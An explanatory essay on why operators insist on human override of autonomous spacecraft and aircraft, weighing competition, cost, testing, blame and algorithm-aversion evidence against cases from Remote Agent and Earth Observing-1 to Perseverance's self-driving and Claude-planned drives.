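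Many malfunctions are minor, so that ratio doesn't mean pilots prevented 157,000 accidents for each one they caused. An aircraft with a broken cabin light or a failed backup part would probably have landed safely anyway. Suppose that removing the pilots would have prevented all 310 accidents. Pilots would still have made flying safer overall if more than one in 157,000 of the malfunctions would have become an accident without them. That seems very likely in today's airliners, since some malfunctions involve an engine or the flight controls.

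But this comparison, like Robert Nagel's count for the X-15, uses an aircraft designed to have a crew, so the observers' reports don't show how many of these malfunctions an airliner designed to fly without pilots would mishandle.

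## Why does the preference persist when it adds little safety?

An override makes sense on a new spacecraft because nobody knows how often the software will fail. That reason weakens as the software builds a good record, and it never applied to overrides that come too late to help. Yet people often want control in both cases. Several competing explanations lead to different predictions about where people will insist on control.

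### Winning the competition to fly

NASA chooses many of its science missions by competition, with reviewers weighing each proposal's scientific return against its cost and risk. *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Amini, Azari and colleagues, 2020) argues that this process pushes engineers toward designs that have flown before, because reviewers see autonomy as a risk even where it could make a mission safer.

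A team can lose by proposing autonomy that would benefit NASA. Suppose a proposal has a one in four chance of selection, and the team expects autonomy to cut that to one in five. The mission would then have to return 25% more science to make up for the lower chance. The actual gain may be much smaller. *Enabling and Enhancing Astrophysical Observations with Autonomous Systems* (Amini, Chien and colleagues, 2019) estimates that safe mode interrupts about 4% of a spacecraft's normal operations, and that software able to diagnose faults and replan could avoid about half of these interruptions. Each observatory would gain about a week of observations a year, which a cautious team could easily give up to protect its chance of selection.

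The best evidence for this explanation is that successful demonstrations have rarely led to routine use. In 1999 an experiment called Remote Agent planned and ran some of Deep Space 1's activities without ground control. In 2005 Deep Impact's probe steered itself into a seven-kilometre-wide comet at ten kilometres per second. On the Mars rover Curiosity, software called AEGIS picks rocks for a laser instrument to analyse. The laser hit the kind of rock the scientists wanted 93% of the time when AEGIS chose the target, compared with 24% when it fired at a preset spot. Yet the 2020 paper by Amini and colleagues reports that science missions still did not regularly use such proven functions.

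The same paper contains evidence that competition can't be the whole explanation. NASA assigns its largest missions, the flagships, to its own centres without a competition, but they didn't regularly use these functions either. Reviewers also accept autonomy when the science is impossible without it. The Swift space telescope, which won a NASA competition, turns by itself toward gamma-ray bursts because they would fade before controllers could respond.

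Reviewers have some reason to be sceptical, too. In 1980 a NASA study group chaired by Carl Sagan complained that the agency's use of machine intelligence was "conservative and unimaginative". It predicted that by 2000 autonomous mission control could cut operating costs to 1% of their 1975 level. That didn't happen, and NASA spent $2.4 billion operating science missions in the ten years to 2020. Many of the people who wrote the two papers develop autonomous systems, so they have an interest in blaming culture for the slow progress.

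By 2026 space agencies had become more supportive of autonomy, but complaints about barriers to it persisted. *Space AI* (2025) finds that agencies increasingly treat autonomy as a strategic goal and fund programmes for it. But *Emerging Technologies for Astrophysics Missions* (2026) reports that participants in a NASA astrophysics workshop still called for removing "systemic barriers" to AI and thought its adoption would depend on trust. Neither source counts how many winning proposals included autonomy, which would be the best test of whether reviewers have changed their minds.

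### Paying for autonomy and testing it

Cost could explain much of the same pattern even if reviewers had no bias. *LLMSat* puts the cost of operating OSIRIS-REx, which brought back a sample from an asteroid, at $283 million over nine years. Suppose an autonomous system cost $100 million to develop and reduced operating costs by a tenth. It would save about $28 million per mission, so it would lose money if only one mission used it but pay for itself if four similar missions did. According to the 2020 paper, NASA's divisions have little incentive to coordinate such investments. The 2019 paper says spacecraft manufacturers have avoided onboard planning because changing how they design and test a craft is expensive and risky.

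Testing is a large part of the cost of autonomy. A command sequence with 30 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2³⁰ possible paths, or about a billion, and a simulator that ran one path per second would take 34 years to try them all. Software that makes its own schedule is even harder to test, since ten tasks that can run in any order allow 3.6 million schedules even if nothing goes wrong. Even simple conditions can be a problem. The Spitzer space telescope fitted one or two extra observations into an 11½-hour period by starting each one when the telescope had stopped shaking, instead of at a fixed time. According to the 2019 paper by Amini and colleagues, Spitzer's team didn't do more of this because it lacked a fast way to model on the ground how the telescope would behave.

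Neural networks are also hard to verify. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) explains that a trained network that controls a spacecraft usually gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can repeat a test exactly. But the inputs are continuous measurements, so no set of tests can cover them all. Mathematical proofs can in principle cover every input, but for neural networks they work only on small problems over short periods. If the software also keeps learning in flight, the facts that a proof relied on may stop being true. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) therefore recommends that engineers verify such a system provisionally and keep checking their assumptions while it operates.

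Traditional tests may also miss the consequences of the software's decisions, because engineers often feed it recorded data that can't change in response. A program that turns the craft the wrong way will still receive the next recorded reading, as though it had turned correctly. Hobbs and colleagues want every test to include a simulator that calculates the effects of each decision, first with the real flight computer and then with real sensors and motors. In flight, a separate guardrail would block any command that broke a fixed limit. It can be much simpler than the network and therefore easier to test. But it also fails if it depends on the same bad measurement, as DART's collision avoidance did.

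Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap", in which engineers don't trust a system enough to test it in flight because they haven't tested it enough. Apollo's automatic landing program had this problem until NASA deleted it.

If cost is the main obstacle, large fleets should adopt autonomy first because they can spread the expense across many spacecraft, and they have. Planet, for example, automatically schedules its large fleet of imaging satellites. Cost and testing can therefore explain why engineers leave many decisions to the ground, but not why people want to add manual control to software that already flies the craft. Manual controls also cost money, and they create more situations to test because a person might take over at any moment.

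### Someone to answer for a loss

An organisation may want a human in charge so that someone is answerable if the spacecraft is lost. Otherwise, the law offers little guidance on who is responsible. Topcu and colleagues say it is an open question who is responsible when a person and an autonomous system share control and nobody can tell which was at fault.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how an operator can take the blame for an accident over which they had only limited control, which protects the reputation of the technology. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Such a mismatch between blame and control is possible in aviation because US rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and give them final authority over it, although software may fly it for most of the journey.

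One of Elish's main cases is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Ice blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the computers stopped protecting the aircraft against a stall. A pilot then pulled the nose up and stalled it. The aircraft's angle to the airflow became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes 20 seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people aboard.

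Elish found that American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes and gave less attention to the tubes, which Airbus knew could ice up and had started to replace, though not yet on this aircraft. Certification rules encourage this focus on pilots because regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the required time to take over. When it hands over as designed and the aircraft crashes, only the pilot appears to have failed.

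The French courts eventually took the opposite view. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), a lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023 because it found imprudence but no indisputable causal link to the crash. On 21 May 2026 an appeals court convicted them of involuntary manslaughter and imposed the maximum fine, €225,000. Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible". Airbus said it would appeal, according to Al Jazeera's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026).

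The verdict shows that a moral crumple zone need not last. It is consistent with Elish's claim, which is mainly about public opinion soon after an accident, since the pilots bore much of the blame for years before the conviction. Elish also gives a case in which the operators escaped blame. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave six known patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the public heard about the overdoses, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

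None of this proves that organisations keep humans in control in order to have someone to blame. Air France had pilots because the A330 needed them. Better evidence would be a company that gave up human control once the law made it liable whether or not a person was in charge. Blame may matter more to the operators. A pilot or flight director who will have to answer for an accident has good reason to demand the power to prevent it.

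### A small say in the result

Some people may simply be more willing to use a machine if they have some control over what it does. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested this with forecasts. Participants saw nine facts about each of 20 real high-school students and predicted each student's percentile on a maths test. They could use their own forecasts or a statistical model's, and they earned more money for greater accuracy. They were told that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

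The first study had 288 participants in a university laboratory, and the second had 816 online. The table shows how many chose the model, grouped by how much they could change its forecasts.

| Permitted changes | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles on each forecast | not tested | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles on each forecast | not tested | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 76% | 71% |
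| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | not tested |

Almost as many people chose to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts by two percentiles as when they could adjust them by ten, though a change of two hardly matters when the model is typically off by more than 17. Participants who could adjust the forecasts were also more accurate, mainly because more of them used the model, even though their adjustments often made its forecasts worse.

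In the second round of a third study, which had 818 participants, those who chose to adjust the model's predictions by up to ten percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who used the predictions unchanged (18.2). Those who chose to adjust them freely were off by 20.3, and those who relied on their own judgment by 24.5. People chose their own methods, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the results suggest that limiting adjustments prevents most of the harm they do.

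People also want control over forecasts made by other people. In another experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues gave some participants a model's forecasts and others a person's. Being able to adjust the forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share who used them by similar amounts, from 46% to 69% for the model's and from 21% to 41% for the person's. Nor do people always distrust algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is compatible with findings of distrust, because people tend to turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) notes that they lose confidence in it faster than in a human who makes the same mistakes.

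It is unclear how much of this applies to astronauts and controllers. The participants were not professional forecasters, a bad forecast cost them at most a few dollars, and they adjusted forecasts far more often than crews override spacecraft. Trained operators may also have information the software lacks. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites cases in which managers spotted and fixed poor statistical forecasts. However, Logg and colleagues found that experienced forecasters relied on algorithms less than other people did, which made them less accurate.

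Experience with a particular machine may matter more than experience in the job. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) reports on 16 robotic search-and-rescue missions. The operators managed the robots closely at first and learned to trust them over time. One said the robots had proved "more capable than I gave them credit for" in the autonomous runs, though probably less efficient than when the operator could "jump in".

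A direct test would ask trained controllers whether they would approve the same docking software for flight with no override, with a HOLD button, or with full manual control. If the button made no difference to approval, that would count against this explanation. If controllers approved the software as often with the button as with full manual control, designers could gain trust with a much less dangerous override than the one NASA requires for crewed spacecraft.

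### Pilots, controllers and scientists

People may also override a machine to show that they are good at their jobs. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) models this mathematically. In the model, only some workers are skilled enough to know when an algorithm is wrong. If only they overrode it, every override would prove skill. Less skilled workers would then override it too, even when the algorithm was more likely to be right. A worker who never overrides the algorithm may also find it hard to justify keeping the job.

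This could describe test pilots, who won manual controls for the Mercury capsule and whose profession rested on flying by hand. It may also help explain why all six Apollo commanders chose to fly the end of the landing themselves, although they had a good safety reason to look for clear ground. But the theory fits some jobs better than others. An office worker can make a bad override without anyone noticing, while a needless manoeuvre near a space station may kill the pilot who makes it. The theory therefore predicts more needless overrides where mistakes do little harm or are hard to trace. It would count against the theory if operators overrode just as often when nobody could see who had done it.

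Controllers have a more obvious interest in keeping humans in the loop, because when autonomy cuts operating costs, it does so partly by reducing the number of controllers. They might resist it for that reason, but evidence that they have is hard to find. Controllers who helped design an autonomous system would also know better than most people what can go wrong with it, so their objections would deserve consideration even if their jobs were at stake.

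Scientists have less to fear for their jobs, but they want to choose their own observations. Amini and colleagues (2019) propose a space telescope that would check for bright dust around a star and cut the observation short if the dust was likely to hide any planets. The telescope could then examine more stars, but an astronomer who had waited years to observe that star might object. *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (2025) describes researchers in general as reluctant to cede even partial control to AI, but it does not measure that reluctance.

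How much scientists object to autonomy probably depends on what the software replaces. AEGIS usually picks rocks to study just after Curiosity has driven somewhere new, before anyone on Earth has seen the place. It gives the scientists extra data without taking a decision away from them. If they resisted this kind of autonomy too, doubts about the quality of the data would explain it better than professional pride.

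### An override that wins acceptance

These explanations suggest that an override may be worth including even if it adds no safety itself. If people refuse to use a safer system without one, including it may save more craft than it loses. Amini and colleagues raised this possibility in 2019 when they asked whether partial autonomy could "placate the concerns of the community". *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) similarly says that autonomy must be introduced in stages, both for technical reasons and so that users will accept it.

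Suppose the old system loses a craft on a fraction *m* of flights and the new automatic one on a smaller fraction *p*. An override adds a net risk *c* to the new system but raises the share of flights that use it from *a* to *b*. Total losses fall if

*b*(*m* − *p* − *c*) > *a*(*m* − *p*)

which simplifies to

*c* < (*m* − *p*)(1 − *a*/*b*)

In Dietvorst and colleagues' second study, the share of people who chose the model rose from 47% to about 70%. With those figures, an override could remove almost a third of the new system's safety advantage and still reduce total losses. If the old system lost one craft in 100 and the new one lost one in 500, the override could add a risk of up to about 1 in 380 before total losses rose. That would more than double the new system's own loss rate, but enough people would switch from the old system to offset the increase.

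An override that nobody uses would add much less risk, since only its equipment could cause harm. The override might also be temporary. In the third study, 30% of the people who could adjust the model in the first round chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who couldn't. But the people who couldn't adjust it made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had not seen how inaccurate their judgment was.

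The argument depends on what people do if they reject the new system. If they keep flying an older, more dangerous craft, persuading them to switch saves lives. If they would otherwise stay on the ground, *m* is zero, and an override that persuades them to fly exposes them to a risk they would have avoided. Astronauts also don't choose their own capsules the way the participants chose a model. An agency chooses for them, and it could require the safer system without offering an override.

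Designers also can't guarantee that an override will stay unused. P1 saw this risk in the abort that one company offered to win trust. Even an unused override may do harm, because engineers may test the software less thoroughly when they expect a person to catch its mistakes. Hitomi's designers similarly relied on controllers when they left out an alarm.

The public may also be falsely reassured. University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, a summary of a talk, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" suggests that human judgment can always overrule the machine, but shared control is more complicated in practice. A company that installs an override mainly to reassure people should tell its operators when the override will not work. Otherwise they may rely on it in an emergency and take the blame afterward for failing to save the craft.

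## What has led operators to accept more autonomy?

A good result in flight evidently doesn't decide whether operators will use an autonomous system again. In 1999, NASA's spacecraft Deep Space 1 tested two such systems. Remote Agent, which planned and ran the craft's activities from a list of goals, met all its test objectives but never controlled another spacecraft. AutoNav, which worked out the craft's position from pictures of asteroids, did worse. That July it failed to find the asteroid Braille, which was dimmer than expected, and Deep Space 1 flew past with almost no close pictures. Yet in 2005 AutoNav steered Deep Impact's probe into its comet.

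### Remote Agent's two turns in command

*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes three programs that worked together. Controllers gave the planner goals, such as running the ion engine for up to 12 hours or spending an hour a day on navigation. The planner used a model of the spacecraft to look up what each goal required. Navigation required pictures of asteroids, so the planner queried AutoNav for which asteroids to use, then scheduled the pictures and the turns that would point the camera.

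The executive broke each task into commands and checked that they had worked. The third program, Livingstone, diagnosed faults by searching for the most likely combination of component states that fitted both the commands and the sensor readings. For example, if the executive had switched a device off but a sensor still showed a current, either the switch had stuck or the sensor was wrong, and other readings might show which. Livingstone could then suggest a repair. If no repair would allow the plan to continue, the executive put the spacecraft into a safe state and requested a new plan from the planner.

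Remote Agent's developers joined the team writing Deep Space 1's flight software in December 1995, and their system was meant to run the spacecraft. In March 1997, 19 months before launch, the project replaced much of that software with code from the Mars Pathfinder lander and reduced Remote Agent to an experiment lasting at most six days. The project also told Remote Agent's developers to keep contact with the flight team to a minimum, so they learned some details of the spacecraft's software only in the last few months.

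Remote Agent was supposed to take control of Deep Space 1 gradually. According to *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999), it would carry out a plan made on the ground for 12 hours before planning for itself for six days. A single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's fault protection could shut it off. The developers compressed the six days into two because the project needed the spacecraft on course for the asteroid Braille. Then an unrelated fault used up a week, and managers skipped the 12-hour run. Nayak and colleagues took this as strong evidence of the managers' confidence, though the managers were also short of time.

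Remote Agent took control on 17 May 1999. The next morning it failed to turn off the ion engine because two parts of the executive were each waiting for the other. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain the pattern behind the error in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. A process checks whether anything has changed, finds nothing, and sleeps until a signal wakes it. If the signal arrives between the check and the sleep, the process misses it and may never wake.

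Havelund and colleagues had found the same kind of error in another part of the code two years earlier, using a program that tries every possible order of events in a simplified model of the software. More than 300 hours of ordinary testing missed the second error, which then appeared within a day of flight. Such an early failure was plausible even after that much testing. By the rule for clean records, 300 hours without a failure can't rule out a rate of one failure per 100 hours, which would give a 24-hour flight about a 21% chance of one. The flight also produced conditions that the tests had not.

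The developers found the cause that afternoon and wrote a correction, but the managers refused to send it because they had barely tested it. They understood the error and had a contingency plan for it, so they let Remote Agent run again without the correction, on a new six-hour scenario that the team had designed overnight. Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives on 21 May.

### Why one success did not lead to another

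Ron Garret, who led the development of one of Remote Agent's components, gave a talk about the project at Google. In *The Remote Agent Experiment*, Garret (2012) called Remote Agent "a resounding technological success, but a political disaster", and said it was the reason NASA had not flown an autonomous mission since. Douglas Bernard, one of the project's leaders, was milder, telling the trade journalist McHale that NASA's chiefs were not ready to give software complete control of such an expensive spacecraft.

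Mission managers also had practical reasons to hesitate, which the developers described in their own report. Bernard and colleagues called writing the list of goals a "black art" that only one or two people on the team could perform. Late changes to the models required so much retesting that the team gave up making them. The planner took 50 to 90 minutes to produce a plan, which was too slow for a crisis. Remote Agent had controlled only some of the craft's systems, and the faults it was meant to handle were simulated. NASA had already spent $8 million, and a science mission would have had to pay for models of the remaining systems.

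Operators were least comfortable with the planner, because they were used to knowing in advance what a spacecraft would do and when. The developers were also alarmed early in the flight, when the planner searched for a plan in a way they had never seen in tests. The plan was fine, and their alarm ended when they traced the difference to a file of asteroid targets.

On the ground, software descended from the planner helped the teams of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity build their daily plans, which people then adjusted and approved. *Modeling Considerations for Developing Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft and Simulators* (2024) lists several missions that used autonomy in space for a particular task, such as descending to an asteroid, but reports no known mission that had run itself for long periods in deep space.

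### Earth Observing-1 took over a step at a time

Garret's claim is too strong if it includes missions closer to Earth. Earth Observing-1, a NASA satellite launched in 2000, planned its own observations for more than 12 years. According to *AI for Science in Space* (2026), the satellite's planner, CASPER, keeps revising a plan as conditions and goals change.

The satellite's team handed over the work in stages. In 2003 the new software first looked for clouds in images without acting on what it found. Next, the satellite carried out plans that a copy of CASPER had made on the ground. That autumn the team let the onboard planner schedule a calibration image, taken in the dark, where a mistake would do little harm. In early 2004 the planner began scheduling real observations, and by spring it could change its plans in response to what the satellite detected. In May the satellite detected heat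 from the lava lake of Mount Erebus, in Antarctica, and took another picture later the same day. By November the team was using the software for normal operations.

Several layers of protection guarded against the same dangers. If the planner scheduled an instrument to stay on too long, for example, the executive could reject the command, and the satellite's original fault protection could still switch the instrument off. A planner error would therefore endanger the satellite only if the other layers also failed.

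The team credited the software with saving more than $1 million a year in operating costs. The value of the extra observations is harder to measure. The old weekly planning could hardly have provided a second look at Erebus within hours, but counting the additional images would not show how many of them scientists wanted.

Circumstances also favoured autonomy. Earth Observing-1 had finished its main mission in 2001, so its owners had less to lose, and lower costs made it easier to justify keeping the satellite going. Deep Space 1's managers had an asteroid to reach in two months and would have gained little from a longer trial. Years of good service persuaded Earth Observing-1's own team, but Amini and colleagues included the satellite among the missions whose proven functions other missions still did not regularly use in 2020.

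### How Mars rovers came to drive themselves

A rover's drivers on Earth usually plan a day's drive from pictures taken the day before. They can safely plan a path only as far as those pictures show the ground clearly. To go farther that day, the rover has to assess the ground on its own.

Perseverance does this with a pair of cameras. A rock appears in slightly different positions in the two images, and the difference gives its distance. If the cameras are a distance *B* apart and one pixel covers an angle *α*, a matching error of one pixel changes the estimated distance *Z* by about

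*δZ* = *Z*²*α* / *B*

For Perseverance's navigation cameras, *B* is about 0.42 metres and *α* about 0.00033 radians. The error is about 8 centimetres at a distance of 10 metres but 1.3 metres at 40 metres. The rover therefore has to keep taking new pictures as it drives.

From these distances the software builds a map of the ground's height. It ranks more than a thousand possible paths by how quickly they lead toward the goal, then checks the most promising ones in more detail. For each position along a path, it calculates whether the rover might tilt too far or scrape its underside on a rock. The rover drives a short way along the best safe path, then repeats the process. If the software can't find a safe path, the rover stops and waits for people. The drivers choose the destination and can mark areas where the rover must not go.

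Perseverance drove 17.7 kilometres in its first Martian year, and its navigation software evaluated the ground for 88% of that distance, according to a 2023 paper by the rover's engineers. They also reported that no earlier rover had driven more than 2.4 kilometres this way. Curiosity had driven about 29 kilometres by then, so its software had evaluated the ground for at most about 8% of that distance.

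JPL operates both Curiosity and Perseverance on Mars, with the same signal delay. The main difference is that Curiosity has to stop while its one computer processes each set of images, which limits it to about 20 metres an hour when it drives itself. Perseverance has a second computer for images and can process them while driving, at up to 120 metres an hour. Curiosity's drivers also became more careful about where it put its wheels after sharp rocks tore holes in them. Autonomous driving therefore offered them less benefit at greater risk, so Curiosity's low figure need not mean that they distrusted the software.

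### Drives planned by a language model

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December along routes planned by an AI model, Anthropic's Claude. The model used pictures and slope data from orbit to choose waypoints, a job that human drivers normally do.

NASA kept its usual checks. Engineers reviewed the routes, and before sending the commands, JPL ran them through a simulated copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. According to Anthropic, the engineers needed to make only minor changes. They made one because ground-level pictures, which the model had not seen, showed some sand ripples more clearly.

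Two safe drives with all these checks are little evidence of how safe the model's routes would be without them. Even if there had been no checks, two successes would be compatible with a failure rate of 78%. It would be more useful to measure how often the engineers have to change a route and how many of those changes prevent damage. NASA could collect that data from every drive while still reviewing the model's plans, much as engineers did when they ran the rocket-destruct software in shadow mode.

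This arrangement is similar to the one used on the ground with the planner's successor twenty years earlier. The AI has taken over some of the work, but a person keeps all the authority and approves the plan before it leaves Earth.

### Rating trust separately from technology

Space agencies rate technology on a scale from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for a system proven in flight. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* proposes a scale for autonomy that rates readiness and trust separately. A group from the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, developed the scale.

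The group's first objection to the ordinary scale is that engineers can measure a thruster's mass and power use, but they can't list every circumstance in which an autonomous system will have to make good decisions. The scale also assumes that a human controller will supply judgment and values. When that controller hands over authority, somebody has to decide whether to trust the machine with it. Engineers also can't easily fly a prototype just to see how it behaves, because a trial in orbit is expensive and a mistake could cause a collision.

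The paper distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, which is how competent the system actually is, given its authority and what could go wrong. It also points out that a system's promoters, engineers, testers and operators, and whoever needs its results, all have to trust it. In Remote Agent's case, its own developers had good reason to trust it after May 1999, and Deep Space 1's managers had trusted it enough to approve a new scenario overnight. But the managers of future missions, who would have had to buy it, had not worked with it.

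A trust rating could do harm if programmes treated a higher score as progress in itself, since people can trust a system too much. The two ratings are most useful when they differ, because managers can then see whether to improve the machine or let people become familiar with it.

### Too little fuel to practise

Satellite operators may have little chance to get to know their satellites. Payload's *Fuel Constraints Impact Uptake of Autonomy In Orbit, Colonel Says* reports an argument that Colonel Owen Stephens, a contracting director in the Space Force, made at a panel in 2026. Pilots learn which of their tasks to automate by flying exercises, he argued, but "we're scared to use our satellites" because they carry a limited supply of fuel.

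The rocket equation gives an idea of the cost. A manoeuvre that changes a satellite's speed by *Δv* uses a mass of propellant

*m* = *M*(1 − e^(−*Δv*/*u*))

where *M* is the satellite's mass and *u* the speed of its exhaust. If *M* is 1,000 kilograms and *u* is 2,200 metres per second, a change of one metre per second uses about 0.45 kilograms. A satellite with 50 kilograms aboard could make about 110 such manoeuvres in its life. If each exercise took ten, 11 exercises would leave nothing for the mission.

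Stephens was talking mainly about learning what to automate, which comes before trusting the automation. But the panel also raised worries about trust, Payload reports. Alarming warnings have led some people to fight the autonomy or turn it off, as a driver might when a car suddenly brakes by itself. Operators may also abandon a system altogether after its first mistake. Regular practice should help with both problems.

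Fuel can't be the only obstacle to testing autonomy. Running software in shadow mode uses no extra fuel, and Remote Agent's developers did most of their testing on the ground. But neither method lets operators watch a real satellite respond to the software's decisions. Refuelling in orbit would let operators replace the fuel used in tests that do, though companies that sell refuelling have a commercial interest in this argument.

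### A mission without commands

AstroForge, a Californian company that hopes to mine asteroids, plans to fly an entire mission without ground control. Wall (2026), in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*, reports that its Autonomy-1 spacecraft is to complete its work in Earth orbit "without a single command from the ground". Communication will be one-way, from the spacecraft to the ground. The company eventually wants a large fleet and thinks steering each craft by hand would cost too much.

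Software called Solo, which runs on top of the company's conventional flight software, will make the decisions. Solo will first run in shadow mode on another spacecraft, DeepSpace-2. According to AstroForge's *DeepSpace-2*, that spacecraft will launch in the last quarter of 2026 to photograph an asteroid.

One shadow flight is a short trial, and AstroForge has little experience to draw on. It could not activate the refining equipment on its first spacecraft, in 2023, and it lost contact with its second, in 2025. Autonomy-1 is also due to fly on the first orbital launch of a new rocket, Stoke Space's Nova, so it may be lost before Solo makes a decision.

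The absence of commands is also a poor measure of autonomy. Sputnik 1 needed no commands because it only broadcast a radio signal. DART, which could not receive commands, hit a satellite in 2005. How much Autonomy-1 proves will depend on how hard its task is and how many faults it has to handle. If AstroForge keeps a working command link but reserves it for rescuing the craft, the company would learn just as much from a success as it would without the link.

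### Four explanations, tested on the cases

Operators might accept autonomy because they have no choice, because they hand over control gradually, because the system flies many times, or because it can do only a few things. The table compares the cases on all four factors.

| Case | No practical alternative | Gradual handover | Many uses | Narrow task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent | No | Planned, then cut short | No | No | No later mission adopted it |
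| AutoNav on Deep Impact | Yes | Partly, through earlier missions | A few | Yes | Accepted for the impact |
| Earth Observing-1 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Routine on that satellite, seldom copied |
| Curiosity's self-driving | For long drives | Yes, over several rovers | Some | Yes | At most 8% of distance |
| Perseverance's self-driving | For long drives | Yes, over several rovers | Yes | Yes | 88% of distance |
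| Rocket-destruct software | No | Yes, in shadow mode | Yes | Yes | Standard on Falcon 9 |

Necessity best explains why operators accepted autonomy on Deep Impact. The probe had to correct its course faster than controllers could respond, toward a comet whose exact shape and orbit nobody knew. Necessity alone was not enough, though. Amini and colleagues add that engineers could model and supervise AutoNav's decisions well enough to trust them. Necessity doesn't explain the autonomy on Earth Observing-1, whose controllers could have carried on as before, or the difference in autonomy between the two rovers, which face the same communication delay.

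In most of the successes, operators handed over control gradually. Deep Space 1's managers skipped the first step for Remote Agent, but they did so because they were willing to go straight to the full test, so skipping it probably didn't put off later missions. A gradual start may matter more for what teams learn from it, as Earth Observing-1's team could find errors at each stage while the stakes were still low.

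The number of flights is the hardest factor to interpret, because people keep flying the systems they already accept. Perseverance's record, for example, is partly a result of its drivers' trust. Flights also seem to persuade only the people who see them. Fighter pilots came to trust their collision-avoidance system partly because it saved colleagues, but a manager planning a mission to Saturn may never have met anyone who worked on Earth Observing-1.

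Limits seem to help operators accept autonomy when they restrict what the software can decide. Operators could turn Remote Agent off at any time, and its run had a fixed end date, but they were still uneasy about its planner, whose next actions they could not easily predict. AutoNav and the rocket-destruct software each make one kind of decision, so engineers can examine the range of possible outcomes beforehand. Earth Observing-1's planner had more freedom, but it mainly chose which pictures to take.

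None of the four covers what operators themselves gain, which may explain the difference between Perseverance and Curiosity. Self-driving lets Perseverance's team reach more rocks in a day, but it slows Curiosity down. Autonomy gave Earth Observing-1's team a cheaper mission. Remote Agent would have required managers of later missions to do work before launch for savings that might come years afterward.

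Six cases are too few to choose between five explanations, particularly when most of the successes had several things in their favour. A better test would improve one thing and leave the rest unchanged. If JPL could make Curiosity's self-driving as fast as Perseverance's and Curiosity's drivers still seldom used it, speed would not explain their reluctance.
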